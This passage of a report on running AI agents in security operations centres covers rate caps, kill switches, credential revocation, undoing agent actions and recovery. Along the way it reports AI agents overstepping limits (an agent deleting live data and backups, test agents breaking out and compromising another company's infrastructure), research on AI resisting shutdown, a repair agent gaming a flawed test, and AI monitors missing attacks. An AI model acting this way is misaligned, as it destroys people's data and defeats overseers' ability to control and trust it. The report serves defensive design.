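The technology outages in November 2026 included one at the National Security Agency. The Associated Press reported that the US director of national intelligence attributed that outage to hurried patching of flaws that AI had found. AI's role there was indirect, and no evidence showed that AI caused the cluster of outages, so the cluster is not further evidence of failing agents. But the agency's outage suggests that operators will be under more pressure to skip staged release as AI finds flaws faster.

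### Why the lack of a SOC disaster proves little

No large outage caused by an AI agent in a SOC seems to be publicly known. This is weak evidence that such agents are safe, mainly because few have had the chance to cause one. In Darktrace's survey, only 14% of respondents said the AI in their SOC could act independently. Many agents can only read data or recommend actions, so their record doesn't show what would happen if they could act alone.

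Companies also have little reason to publish smaller failures. CrowdStrike and Cloudflare had to explain theirs because much of the world had noticed. If an agent isolated 40 laptops at an insurance company, the help desk would release them and outsiders would probably never hear about it. Mistakes of this size do happen in tests, such as the simulated seaport exercise, where analysts had to reverse blocks that their AI assistant had made unintentionally. The failure that a SOC should fear most is an agent dismissing a real attack, which might look in a public report like an ordinary break-in that nobody caught in time.

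The table lists the five conventional failures and the PocketOS deletion. Identifying the missing checks is partly a matter of judgment, especially for Microsoft, which didn't describe its tests in detail.

| Incident | Type of failure | Missing check | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | A data file crashed the program that read it | A test of the new rule in the real sensor, and staged release | CrowdStrike withdrew the file |
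| Microsoft Defender, January 2023 | A false detection deleted harmless files | A trial of the new data in audit mode | Microsoft disabled the rule, then corrected the data |
| SentinelOne, May 2025 | An outdated system replaced working settings with an empty copy | A rule against deleting every route | Engineers restored the routes |
| Cloudflare, November 18, 2025 | An oversized file crashed the software that handles traffic | A size check before release, and a fallback to the last good file | Engineers put back an old file |
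| Cloudflare, December 5, 2025 | A kill switch exposed an old bug | A test of the switch on that kind of rule, and staged release | Engineers reversed the change |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | An AI agent deleted live data and its backups | An approval gate for deletion, and backups that the agent couldn't reach | Nothing, since the deletion took only nine seconds |

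## Halting an agent that is misbehaving

The agent that deleted PocketOS's database took nine seconds, too fast for anyone to stop it by hand. Some of a SOC's controls therefore have to work before a person notices a problem.

Suppose an agent misreads a new detection rule and wrongly isolates one computer every two seconds. The on-call analyst needs five minutes to notice, find the cause and stop it, and by then the agent has isolated 150 computers. Ordinary software that capped the agent at five isolations an hour would have stopped it after the first five.

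American Banker's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* describes an expensive case of missing limits in another industry. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital accidentally reactivated an old test program that had no throttle, and the program's mistaken trades cost the firm $440 million in 45 minutes.

### Five layers, in the order they act

| Layer | What it watches | What it does | Who resets it | How it fails |
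|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on reach | The type and target of each request | Refuses anything that isn't on a written list | The owner of the affected systems, by changing the list | The list is too broad, or the agent has another route |
| Cap | The number of actions in a period | Holds further actions | The passing of time, or a shift lead who raises it for one incident | Slow mistakes stay under it |
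| Small first batch | The results of the first few actions | Holds the rest until a check passes | An analyst, or software that runs the check | The harm appears after the check |
| Automatic halt | Warning signs in the agent's activity | Pauses the agent | Someone who has found the cause | It misses the sign, or halts a healthy agent |
| Kill switch | Nothing, because a person does the watching | Stops the agent and withdraws its access | A manager, once the team understands the fault | Nobody uses it in time, or it doesn't reach everything |

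A limit on what the agent can reach is the only layer that caps the damage however long the fault lasts. If the agent can isolate only the 40 laptops in one office, it can't isolate any others. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, of whom 70% let AI do things that would have needed human approval a year earlier. Most agreed that limiting an AI's access matters more than predicting every threat, but a quarter named defining what an agent may do as one of their two main controls, the lowest share for any control. Raghu Nandakumara of the security company Illumio says teams plan to tighten permissions once they understand the agent better, but rarely do so.

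A cap on how many machines an agent can isolate per hour should count over the previous 60 minutes. If the count restarts on the hour, an agent with a cap of five can isolate five machines at 3:59 and five more at 4:00. The cap should also cover all copies of the agent together, because ten copies with a cap of five each could isolate 50 machines. Even a well-designed cap only limits how fast a faulty agent can do damage. At five an hour, an agent that nobody is watching could wrongly isolate 120 machines in a day.

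Caps also hinder the response to real attacks. If ransomware reaches 40 workstations, five isolations an hour is nearly useless. An attacker could also use up the allowance first by provoking five wrongful isolations. The sixth request should page an analyst who can raise the cap.

When an agent has many targets, it helps to start with a small batch. An agent set to isolate 40 machines would isolate a few, then wait while a person or another program checks that those machines show signs of an attack. If eight of the 40 were wrong, a random first batch of two would include none of them 64% of the time, and a batch of five 31% of the time. Separate software should pick the batch at random, since the agent might start with the clearest cases. Under the exponential model used earlier for breakout times, a two-minute check gives an intruder about a 7% chance of spreading in the meantime. Finding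 the mistakes through help desk complaints would take far longer.

### Choosing a trigger for an automatic halt

Possible warning signs include a burst of actions, repeated requests for actions the agent isn't permitted to take, and a rise in isolations that the help desk reverses. Reversals are the best evidence of a fault, but they come late. A burst is visible within seconds but may have an innocent cause.

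Past activity gives a starting point for the threshold. If an agent correctly isolates 25 machines a week, at random times, a rule that halts it after two isolations in the same hour would cause about 1.7 needless halts a week. A threshold of three would cause one about every 12 weeks, and a threshold of four would cause one about every six years.

Real isolations can come in clusters, though, because a spreading attack can justify six in ten minutes. A simple count would therefore often halt the agent in the middle of an attack. A better trigger leaves out isolations supported by independent evidence, such as the EDR tool's own record of a password theft, and counts only the rest.

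The right sensitivity depends on the cost of a needless halt, H, and the damage that a justified halt prevents, D. Halting is better when the chance that the agent is misbehaving is above H / (H + D). In the invented figures below, each wrongly isolated workstation costs $200, and D is the damage that would otherwise happen before a person stepped in.

| Situation | H | D | Halt if the chance is above |
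|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet night, no cap | $3,000 | $30,000 | 9% |
| Quiet night, cap of five an hour | $3,000 | $1,000 | 75% |
| Fast intruder may be inside, no cap | $34,500 | $30,000 | 53% |

So a SOC with a tight cap can use a much less sensitive trigger, and will have fewer needless halts. If false alarms were frequent, staff would probably also learn to restart the agent without investigating, much as people who are prompted often learn to click "approve".

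Someone also has to decide what happens if nobody responds to a warning. OpenAI changed its rule after an incident in July 2026. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) recounts how about 1,200 OpenAI agents in a test of hacking ability found a way to communicate with each other and broke out onto the internet, and 700 of them compromised the infrastructure of the AI company Hugging Face. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI's monitoring tools should now alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something concerning. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that it's a false alarm, they must pause the training run or test.

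The default of halting when in doubt is worth copying. The timing is much too slow for containment, because the agent in the example would isolate 1,800 machines in an hour.

OpenAI's monitor is an AI model that reads the agents' written reasoning, which may not reflect what they are doing. Anthropic also uses AI to monitor AI. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, ten times each. The monitoring missed half of the attacks all ten times, and caught only eight of them all ten times. An AI monitor may detect problems that no simple rule covers, but a SOC shouldn't rely on one to count isolations when ordinary software can do it without error.

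### The kill switch

A kill switch lets a person stop the agent immediately for reasons the automatic rules don't cover. It should have several settings. Sultan Meghji, a former chief innovation officer at the US bank regulator FDIC, told American Banker that a mature program can first throttle an AI, constrain it, or require human approval, and stop it completely only as a last resort. Axios describes a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft with a similar range of settings. An operator can halt a single request, a session, an agent, or a whole company account, and the product then blocks the credentials the agent needs.

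Anyone on shift should be able to press the switch, but fewer people should be able to restart the agent. A needless halt usually does less harm than a runaway agent, which in the example affects another 30 machines for every minute an analyst spends looking for a manager at 3 a.m.

Analysts who are allowed to halt an agent may still hesitate to do it. Perez describes a man who fell and got caught in an escalator near Boston in February 2026. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. A SOC can make hesitation less likely by stating in advance which signs justify a halt, running drills, and never blaming an analyst for a halt that proves unnecessary. The drills should cover every kind of task the agent does, since Cloudflare's kill switch caused an outage the first time engineers used it on a new kind of rule.

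### What "stopped" has to mean

Pressing the switch may stop only the program that the analyst can see. An agent has really stopped when four things are true:

1. The systems it acts on refuse its new requests. This comes first because a running agent can create new jobs faster than anyone can cancel them.
2. Its credentials no longer work, including any it has passed to other programs.
3. Its sub-agents, the helper agents it has started, have ended. The SOC needs a record of every task the agent has handed on, as *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) recommends, or it won't know what to look for.
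4. Nothing is left in a queue. If the EDR tool has accepted commands to isolate 30 laptops that are switched off, it could isolate them when their owners start work at nine, hours after the halt.

Ordinary agent software doesn't reliably meet these conditions. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested the stop controls in six widely used open-source frameworks for building agents. In all six, under some circumstances, an action still took effect after the framework had reported the run as canceled.

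Approval gates had a related fault. Five of the frameworks can pause an agent until a person approves an action, but in all five, other actions in the same step went ahead during the pause. If an agent needed approval to disable the accountant's account and tried to email her bank in the same step, the email would be sent before the analyst could say no.

Khan also measured how often models combine actions this way. On tasks designed to invite it, GPT-4o did so in 14% of runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4%. On more natural tasks, models made their changes one at a time. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 are old models, so the rates are weak evidence about current agents, but the fault is in the frameworks and doesn't depend on the model.

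Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, explain how an agent's actions can continue after it appears to have halted. In their example, the controller receives confirmation that a task is canceled, revokes the agent's access token and sees its program exit, but another machine has already accepted a job from the agent and completes it anyway. They propose putting a barrier at each system that can carry out an action, to block anything that relies on the revoked authority. In a small test, the barriers blocked a late action that had gone through in three runs without them.

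Their method can return three answers: stopped, not stopped, or unknown. A system that doesn't reply counts as unknown, however long the team waits. That is a good rule for a SOC too. Many organizations would often get "unknown", because only 49% of those in Zorz's survey can see and audit every action an agent takes.

Ending every sub-agent can also interrupt legitimate work. If two agents share a sub-agent, stopping it for one also stops its work for the other. Zhu and Wang let shared work continue only if it has current permission from a separate source.

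### Access tokens that outlive the halt

An agent usually proves its identity with an access token, a digital pass that expires after a set time. Many systems check only that the token is genuine and hasn't expired, without contacting the service that issued it. Disabling the agent's account stops it from getting new tokens, but these systems will accept its current one until it expires.

Suppose the agent gets a one-hour token at 3:10 and the analyst disables its account at 3:20. The token remains valid until 4:10, long enough to isolate another 1,500 machines. If tokens lasted five minutes, the agent could isolate at most 150 more.

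NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026), a working paper from the US standards agency, favors short-lived credentials and the ability to disable an agent's identity rapidly. If tokens are very short-lived and the service that renews them fails, an agent that is working properly stops within minutes, possibly during an attack. Alternatively, each system can check every request with the issuer, which cuts off a disabled agent immediately but makes every action depend on the issuer being available.

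Revoking an agent's credentials also has to cut off any agents it delegated to. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), which sets out a way to govern AI agents through contracts and credentials, proposes that revoking a credential should also invalidate every credential derived from it, including those of sub-agents. This would not cancel jobs that another system accepted before the halt.

Revoking an agent's access is more disruptive when the agent shares a person's identity. Zorz (2026), in *AI agent governance has an off switch problem*, reports that at most companies in a survey of 214 leaders, agents can sign in with the credentials of the person they work for. Cutting off such an agent could lock out the analyst who is trying to repair the damage.

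### Why the halt has to sit outside the agent

If the agent has to process a "stop" command, the halt can fail for the same reason the agent is misbehaving. Its software may have crashed or got stuck in a loop, or it may be following an attacker's hidden instructions.

A capable agent might also resist being halted. Perez reviews theoretical results and experiments on AI systems that resist shutdown, and argues that the controls must not depend on the agent's cooperation, because nobody can guarantee a stop from inside it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face got past controls meant to isolate them, though they weren't resisting a shutdown order. No SOC agent is known to have done anything similar, but an external halt is still worth having because it also handles more ordinary failures.

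Khan built a small program that every action has to pass through before it takes effect. It blocked all the failures found in the six frameworks and added about a thousandth of a second to each change. The protection works only if the agent has no other way to act, so one password forgotten in a script would defeat it.

A SOC agent is harder to halt because its job includes disabling accounts and isolating computers. An analyst who suddenly revokes the agent's credentials at 3 a.m. looks a lot like an intruder, and the agent could mistake her actions for an attack and lock her out before she finishes. The accounts and computers used to halt the agent therefore belong on the list of targets it may never act on.

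### Stopping the defender without leaving the network open

Turning off most misbehaving software is safe, but turning off a security agent removes a defense. An attacker who knows what triggers the halt could set it off just before attacking. Perez compares complex systems to chemical plants, where an abrupt shutdown can cause the release it was meant to prevent, so operators shut them down in a planned order.

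A system fails open if it lets activity through when a control stops working, and fails closed if it blocks the activity. The agent's approval gate should fail closed: if the gate crashes, the agent can't act. For the network that the agent protects, the choice is harder. If the agent is down when someone signs in to the accountant's account at 3:12, the SOC has four options:

| Fallback | What happens to the sign-in | Main weakness |
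|---|---|---|
| Fail open | The session continues and the alert waits | An intruder has the rest of the night |
| Fail closed | The sign-in service blocks it, along with every other sign-in that raises an alert | Employees who are traveling can't work |
| Fixed playbook | Software ends the session if the address is on a list of known hostile ones | It misses anything the list doesn't cover |
| People | An on-call analyst investigates | It takes longer, and she can handle only so many |

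The right fallback depends on the alert. NIST recommends failing closed only "where appropriate". Administrators' accounts are a reasonable case, because there are few users to inconvenience and an intruder could do great harm. Playbooks can cover clear-cut attacks on ordinary accounts, and analysts can take the remaining serious cases. Failing open is tolerable for minor alerts, as long as they stay in the queue until someone reads them.

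The SOC can often avoid stopping the agent completely. If the agent is isolating the wrong machines, the SOC can withdraw its authority to isolate and let it continue gathering evidence for analysts. That isn't safe if an attacker may have manipulated the agent, because its findings would then be as doubtful as its actions.

A SOC needs a fallback even if its agent never misbehaves. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. Perez explains that the company couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, and full access to the public one returned only on July 1. Few SOCs would have depended on a three-day-old model, but an established one could disappear just as suddenly.

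### Whether staff can absorb the returned work

Falling back to people works only if there are enough of them. Suppose a SOC gets 400 alerts a day, its agent closes 320, and each alert takes an analyst 15 minutes. Four analysts have 32 hours a day between them and normally need 20 for the 80 alerts that reach them. With the agent halted, all 400 alerts reach them, which is 100 hours of work a day. They can handle 128, and the other 272 go unread.

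After a two-day halt, 544 alerts are waiting. With 12 spare hours a day, the analysts would need more than 11 days to clear them. They could give the backlog to the repaired agent, but only if they trusted it again.

The SOC can cope better if it sets priorities. If 40 of the 400 daily alerts are high-severity, investigating them takes 10 hours, and the team has time for all of them and 88 others. The SOC should decide in advance which alerts will go to playbooks and which will wait. It could also arrange outside help in advance, since this is hard to find during an incident.

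### Do kill switches contain AI incidents?

Some security professionals think the attention to kill switches is misplaced. In an opinion article, *Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents*, Smith (2026) argues that kill switches are obsolete but containment is still viable. The PocketOS deletion supports this view, since tighter permissions would have prevented it and a kill switch would not. Meghji argues in American Banker that most institutions haven't defined what abnormal behavior looks like, so nobody would press the switch until the damage was done.

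Perez had two language models classify incidents of AI harm from a public database, and found that nobody had stopped the system in roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents he retained. Among incidents with agents where a stop had been possible, what was missing was mostly the technical means to do it. The incidents include deepfakes, fraud and vehicle accidents, so the 80% figure is a poor guide to SOCs. It also doesn't measure how well stopping a system works when someone tries it.

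A kill switch is one layer among several, and Perez himself wants more ways to stop AI systems, at several points. A switch alone is a weak defense, because in the isolation example the company loses 150 machines before anyone presses it. With neither a switch nor a cap, it would lose 1,800 an hour, and with only the cap, it would lose 120 a day until someone ended the fault. Smith is right that containment does more in the first few minutes, so a SOC that has neither containment nor a switch should start with caps and limits on reach. It will still need a switch for faults that stay within those limits, such as an agent that starts closing the wrong alerts.

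### How fast organizations can cut off an agent

Organizations have reason to prepare, since 41% say that an AI agent has led to a security incident (Livingston, 2026, *The AI agent kill switch problem*). Four surveys from 2026 asked about stopping AI systems, and all the sponsors have some interest in the answers. ISACA, a professional association that sells training and credentials in AI security, polled more than 3,400 people in IT audit, security and related fields, and *The AI security gap* (ISACA, 2026) reports the share that test their shutdown process. Okta, which published *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026), sells identity software. The polling platform Gather conducted the survey of 214 leaders that Zorz describes for NewCore, whose chief executive argues that identity systems are the natural place to control agents. Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance products to banks, surveyed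 US bankers.

| Sponsor | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ISACA | More than 3,400 professionals | 56% don't know how fast they could halt an AI system, 32% say within an hour, and 7% say longer |
| ISACA | Same poll | 12% have a documented shutdown process that they test regularly |
| Okta | 306 security executives | 26% can revoke an agent's access in minutes and 55% within hours, while 5% can't identify or stop a rogue agent |
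| NewCore | 214 leaders | Two in three can't cut off an agent in a single move |
| Wolters Kluwer | 230 US bankers | 34% say kill-switch procedures are where their bank is least prepared |

The figures from bankers are weaker than American Banker's headline suggests. Its 72% includes the 38% who chose the reporting of AI failures as their weakest area, and a bank's weakest area may still be adequate. ISACA's 56% is also uncertain, because an auditor may not know what the security team can do. Among ISACA's European respondents, 21% said they could halt a system within half an hour and 59% didn't know.

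Companies with clear ownership of their agents seem to halt them faster. In the NewCore survey, companies where each agent has a named owner were nearly three times as likely to be able to cut off an agent in one step. Okta found that 50% of companies that rated their own controls as advanced could revoke access in minutes. Neither result shows that ownership or better controls make halting faster, because well-run companies probably have these and can also halt agents quickly.

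All these answers are estimates, and none is specific to SOCs. A SOC can get a better figure by halting a test agent that has a valid token, a running sub-agent and a queued job, then measuring the time from pressing the switch to the last action that takes effect.

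## Undoing an agent's actions and putting it back to work

When an analyst stops the agent that misread a detection rule, the 150 computers it isolated are still off the network, and correcting the agent's instructions won't reconnect them. If she reconnects them before she stops the agent, it may isolate them again.

The SOC therefore has three separate jobs: stopping the agent, restoring it to a version that works, and repairing the effects of what it did. Stopping the agent comes first, but the repairs shouldn't wait until it is corrected, because people need their computers back and finding the fault could take days. theCUBE Research's *The New Measure of Cyber Recovery* points out that restoring an agent doesn't undo the records it created or the processes it started in other systems.

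Researchers have paid little attention to these repairs. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents that keep their memory between tasks, found that only 27 of 435 works included any form of rollback (returning a system to an earlier known-good state). Even fewer included a way to undo an effect outside the agent, such as a payment or a deletion.

### Reversal, restoration and compensation

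A direct reversal is a command that cancels an earlier one, such as releasing a computer from isolation. Restoration puts back a saved copy of whatever the agent changed or removed. A compensating action, such as sending an email to correct a false one, offsets an action that can't be reversed.

*POLAR* (2026) traces compensation to the Saga pattern, which Garcia-Molina and Salem published in 1987 for long database jobs. Each step of a job has a compensating step, and if the job fails partway, the system runs the compensating steps for every step it has finished.

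| What the agent did | How to undo it | What the SOC needs | What may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated a computer | Reversal: reconnect it | A working EDR console, and a check that no intruder is on the computer | Lost working hours |
| Disabled an account | Reversal: re-enable it | Evidence that no intruder has the password | Work that the user missed |
| Removed an email | Restoration from quarantine | A copy that hasn't expired | A deadline that the recipient missed |
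| Deleted a firewall rule | Restoration from a saved copy | The rule, its place in the list, and a check against newer rules | Connections that failed in the meantime |
| Killed a program, losing the evidence in its memory | Restoration if someone copied the memory first, otherwise compensation: collect logs and network records | A memory copy made before the action | Gaps in the evidence |
| Sent a false message | Compensation: send a correction | A list of everyone who received it | Decisions that people made after reading it |

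Even easy reversals need care. If three of the 150 isolated computers really were compromised, releasing all 150 at once would let the intruder back in. The team can first check each computer against the EDR tool's own records, release those with no sign of an attack, and investigate the rest.

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for restoring something exactly. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full. Whoever undoes the action must already have the authority to restore that state without another person's help. The third condition is that nobody outside has seen the changed state or acted on it. A message to the accountant's bank fails this condition even if there is a good backup.

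People can disagree about whether an action meets these conditions. Waghmare and Sufi rated how hard it would be to undo the effects of 536 software tools that agents use. Sufi then reviewed a sample of 148 tools with an AI's help. His ratings matched the draft ratings for only 75 of them, and he rated 67 of the others as harder to undo. A SOC would do better to test its undo commands than to trust a label marking an action as reversible.

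### What makes undo possible

Most of the work of undoing an action has to happen before the agent takes it:

1. **Record the earlier state.** Ordinary software saves the setting, file or rule that the agent is about to change, in a place the agent can't alter. If the save fails, the action waits for a person.
2. **Log the action with its cause and approval.** The entry gives the exact command, its target, the alert and evidence behind it, the version of the agent, and the name of anyone who approved it. NIST proposes linking each action to the request and approval behind it, in records that resist tampering.
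3. **Prepare the inverse.** The software stores the command that would reverse the action and confirms that someone has permission to run it. For a message, the inverse might be a draft correction and a list of recipients.
4. **Check for later changes.** Before reversing anything, the team compares the current state with the state the agent left behind. If they differ, someone has made a change since, and a person should decide what to keep.
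5. **Reverse in dependency order.** This usually means starting with the latest action. If the agent turned off a service and then quarantined the program file it runs, the team has to restore the file before it turns the service on. Similarly, a server that checks passwords should come back before the laptops whose users need to sign in.
6. **Verify the result.** A message saying that a command succeeded doesn't prove that the accountant can open the payroll system. The team should check the system itself and, for important actions, ask the person affected.

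The first three steps take almost no time for an account setting, but copying a server's memory can take minutes that a fast attacker would use. In that case the SOC might isolate the server first, which leaves its programs running, and copy the memory before anyone kills those programs.

The saved records also have to last at least as long as a mistake can go unnoticed. In the earlier example of the firewall rule for the annual tax filing, a copy kept for 90 days could be gone before anyone noticed that the rule was missing.

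### When the saved copy is out of date

Suppose that on Monday an agent saves a copy of all the firewall's rules and then deletes that tax rule. On Tuesday, an engineer adds a rule that blocks an address an intruder has been using. On Wednesday, the finance department can't file its taxes, and an analyst traces the problem to the agent's deletion.

If she restores Monday's copy of the whole firewall, the tax connection works again, but Tuesday's block disappears and the intruder can reconnect. The firewall is then back to its state before the agent's mistake, so a check that only compared it with the saved copy would pass.

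She should restore only the missing rule and check its position in the list. Many firewalls apply the first rule that matches a connection, so if the tax rule is broad and she puts it above the block, it could let the intruder through.

Restoring an account carries the same danger. An old copy of its settings might bring back a forwarding rule the intruder created or access rights the company has since withdrawn.

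Waghmare and Sufi tested this problem on text files. They simulated an agent's edit followed by a colleague's, then tried to undo only the agent's. Restoring the whole saved file erased the colleague's work in all eight cases. Restoring it only if nobody had changed the file since the agent's edit kept the colleague's work every time, but left the agent's mistake for a person to fix. A third method removed only the agent's changes in the four cases where the two edits were in different paragraphs, and made no changes in the four where they were on the same line.

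A careless undo command can even reverse the wrong action. In a test with Git, which programmers use to track changes to code, the command for undoing the latest change took a colleague's newer change out of the project's history and kept the agent's. (The colleague's file itself survived on disk.)

These small tests were built to expose particular faults, so they don't show how often the faults occur in practice. The later edits also always finished before the undo began. In a SOC, systems may change while the team is repairing them, which is a harder problem.

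### Research on undo for AI agents

The best evidence that undo helps an agent comes from STRATUS (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025), a system from IBM and two universities that repairs faults in cloud services. STRATUS blocks any action that has no undo command. It also makes some destructive actions recoverable, for example by moving a file to backup storage when the agent tries to delete it.

STRATUS attempts repairs in batches of up to 20 commands. It records the system's state before each batch and measures the fault's severity afterward with a weighted count of alerts, broken service commitments and unhealthy machines. If the system is worse than before, STRATUS undoes the commands in reverse order.

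Chen, Pan and colleagues tested it on 13 simulated cloud failures, using OpenAI's GPT-4o:

| Version | Failures repaired |
|---|---|
| One attempt only | 2 of 13 (15.4%) |
| Several attempts, without undo | 3 of 13 (23.1%) |
| Several attempts, with undo | 9 of 13 (69.2%) |

Retrying helped little without undo, apparently because each failed repair left the system harder to fix. The best competing agent repaired six.

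In a second test, STRATUS repaired 9 of 18 failures, but this result is weaker evidence of its ability. In eight of the problems, it exploited a flaw in the test by restarting a component, which removed the simulated fault but might not fix a real one.

The comparison between versions is more useful than the success rates, since GPT-4o is a 2024 model and the test covered only 13 failures. A better model would probably get more repairs right the first time and need to undo fewer.

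STRATUS dealt only with IT operations, and two of its assumptions would cause trouble in a SOC. It allows only one agent at a time to change the system, while in a SOC, analysts, IT staff and attackers may all be making changes. Its measure of severity also counts alerts, and a security agent could lower that count just by closing them.

A second approach lets an agent retry from an earlier point. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes software that saves the agent's working memory and project files together. When the agent gets stuck, it picks an earlier save, and the software restores both and adds notes on what went wrong. On 82 software engineering tasks, an agent that used GPT-5.4 and kept going without rewinding completed 62.2%. The version that could rewind did better than both this agent and one that restarted from the beginning with notes.

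AgentRewind can't undo network requests or calls to outside services. It therefore can't undo most of a SOC agent's actions, since isolating a computer or disabling an account is a request to another system. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes Planarian, which covers some of this gap by recording a compensating action for each remote change. Planarian depends on those compensating actions existing and working.

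Restoring an agent to an earlier point can also make it repeat actions it has already taken. In an example from *ACRFence* (2026), an agent pays a dishonest supplier, who then deliberately crashes it. The restored agent doesn't remember the payment, so it pays again under a new reference number, and the bank treats this as a separate transaction. None of the 12 agent frameworks in the paper's survey ensures that an action happens only once. A restored SOC agent could similarly disable an account again just after an analyst has re-enabled it. To prevent such repeats, software outside the agent should assign each action's reference number and check the log for completed actions before letting the agent continue.

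None of these experiments involved security operations. Zhuang and colleagues tested software engineering, and Waghmare and Sufi tested files, code histories, databases and web browsers. There seems to be no published success rate for undoing a SOC agent's actions, so each SOC has to measure its own.

### Who has practiced recovery

Few organizations seem to have tested how they would handle an incident involving AI or an agent. In 2026, theCUBE Research interviewed 25 technology and security leaders, 19 of whom had agents in production. *Human in the loop is not yet an AI agent recovery plan* (Faye, 2026) reports that none of the 19 let agents take high-risk actions without a person, but only four of the 25 had run such a test. Eleven acknowledged gaps in their ability to reconstruct what an agent had done across their systems. *AI cyber resilience and the trust gap* (SiliconANGLE, 2026)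 adds that some of the four had run only part of an exercise.

These shares are very uncertain because they come from only 25 interviews. Even if theCUBE had chosen the leaders at random, four out of 25 would be consistent with about 6% to 35% of organizations, and eleven out of 25 with about 27% to 63%. The eleven may also be an undercount, because an organization that has never tried to reconstruct an agent's actions may not know that it can't.

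Larger surveys had similar results but asked different questions. ISACA found that 71% of organizations had run no exercises for AI incidents and only 3% had mature, formal instructions for handling them (Mascellino, 2026, *AI Incident Response Readiness Lags Behind AI Adoption, ISACA Finds*). Those exercises would also cover attackers' use of AI and employees' misuse of it, so an organization could have run one without practicing how to undo an agent's actions.

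Campus Technology's *Survey* (2026) reports that 94% of more than 300 IT decision-makers were confident that their recovery plans covered AI agents, while 32% tested the plans monthly. Keepit, which conducted the survey, sells backup services. Monthly testing is a demanding standard, and some of the other 68% may test quarterly.

A recovery drill would show whether the confidence is justified. For example, a test agent could isolate 10 spare laptops, disable five test accounts, quarantine 20 emails and close one alert about a staged attack. An engineer would then make a legitimate change to one of the accounts. Analysts who haven't seen the list of actions would try to find and undo all 36 using only the logs. The SOC would record how many they found, how long the repairs took, and whether the engineer's change survived.

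The drill should also include the people who depend on the systems. theCUBE Research recommends testing whether employees can do their work again, since an application can be running while its users are still locked out. It also recommends using exercises to settle who decides that a system is safe to reconnect.

### Reopening alerts that the agent wrongly closed

When an agent wrongly closes an alert, the team has to reopen it and find out what the intruder has done since.

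Suppose the agent lost access to the mail logs 20 days ago. Its searches returned no records instead of an error, and it took this to mean nothing was wrong. One of the alerts it closed was about the strange sign-in to the accountant's account, and the intruder's forwarding rule has been copying her invoices ever since.

The team first needs to find every alert that the same fault could have affected. If the agent closes 320 alerts a day and lost access to the mail logs 20 days ago, it has closed 6,400 alerts since then. Checking them all at 15 minutes each would take 1,600 hours. But if the agent's log records which searches each closure relied on, the team can pick out the closures that used the mail logs. If those make up 5% of the total, the team has 320 alerts to check, which would take 80 hours. Without that record, the team would have to guess which alerts to reopen.

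Analysts can start with alerts about administrators and people who handle money. They should repeat the searches in the original logs and ignore the agent's summaries, which contain the mistake. A repaired agent can help, but an analyst should confirm its decision if it closes an alert again. The team should also check a random sample of the other 6,080 closures, in case the fault affected more than the mail searches.

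For each alert that turns out to be real, investigators have to search forward from the original date. In the accountant's case, they would look for other accounts the intruder's address had signed in to, messages the forwarding rule had sent out, and any passwords or payment details in those messages. They would then contain the attack as usual, and might also need to take compensating actions, such as warning customers about fraudulent invoices.

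Old logs may no longer exist. Mandiant's median time to discover espionage is 122 days, so a SOC that kept logs for 90 days would have lost the earliest evidence in more than half of such cases. The team can still check for traces an intruder may have left, such as forwarding rules, new accounts and unfamiliar programs. If it finds none, it should record the alert as unresolved, because an intruder could have stolen data three months ago without leaving any traces that remain today.

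### Returning the agent to service

The agent should stay off, or limited to tasks the fault can't affect, until the team has found the cause. In the example above, the cause was a lost connection to the mail logs. Other possible causes include a new model, a reworded instruction or text that an attacker wrote. The agent's explanation of the mistake is weak evidence, because it may not reflect what happened. The team can test a suspected cause by changing only that and seeing whether the mistake disappears.

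If an attacker's text caused the failure, the agent's saved memory may contain that text. The team then has to restore a copy of the memory from before the agent read the text, or clear the memory completely.

Once the team has a fix, it tests the agent by replaying past cases with tools that can't change anything. The team should replay the failed case many times, because an agent that still made the mistake one time in 10 would pass a single replay 90% of the time, but would pass 29 in a row only about 5% of the time. The team should also replay variations on the failed case, to check that the fix works for more than the exact example, and ordinary cases the agent used to get right, to check that the fix hasn't broken something else.

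The agent then needs new credentials because the SOC revoked its old ones when halting it. NIST's proposed recovery steps include reissuing credentials and revalidating the agent's behavior. NIST also proposes that teams test whether their fixes work before an agent acts autonomously again.

The agent should return at a lower autonomy level than before. If it used to isolate workstations by itself, an analyst would approve each isolation until the repaired version had built up a new track record. The SOC could then reduce its checks as it would for a new agent. The agent can resume other kinds of work sooner if the fault didn't affect them.

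If the team can't find the cause of a failure, it can still use the agent after removing the permission involved, such as the right to isolate computers. Wrongly closed alerts are harder to prevent this way, so an agent that dismissed real attacks for unknown reasons should only recommend closures and leave each decision to an analyst.

Managers will be under pressure to skip some of this while hundreds of unread alerts pile up. The Cloud Security Alliance's *How AI Is Reshaping Enterprise Resiliency* advises security teams to know what evidence they need before restoring an agent's autonomy. The SOC should write those requirements down before the agent first goes into service, when nobody is waiting for it to be restored.

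## What official guidance and law require

Most official documents about AI agents are non-binding advice. The EU has binding rules on human oversight of AI, but many SOC agents may fall outside them.

### The Five Eyes guidance

On May 1, 2026, six cyber security agencies from the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US) released joint guidance on AI agents (CISA, 2026). *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* lists the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) first among the agencies. Its strictest advice is that organizations "should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks".

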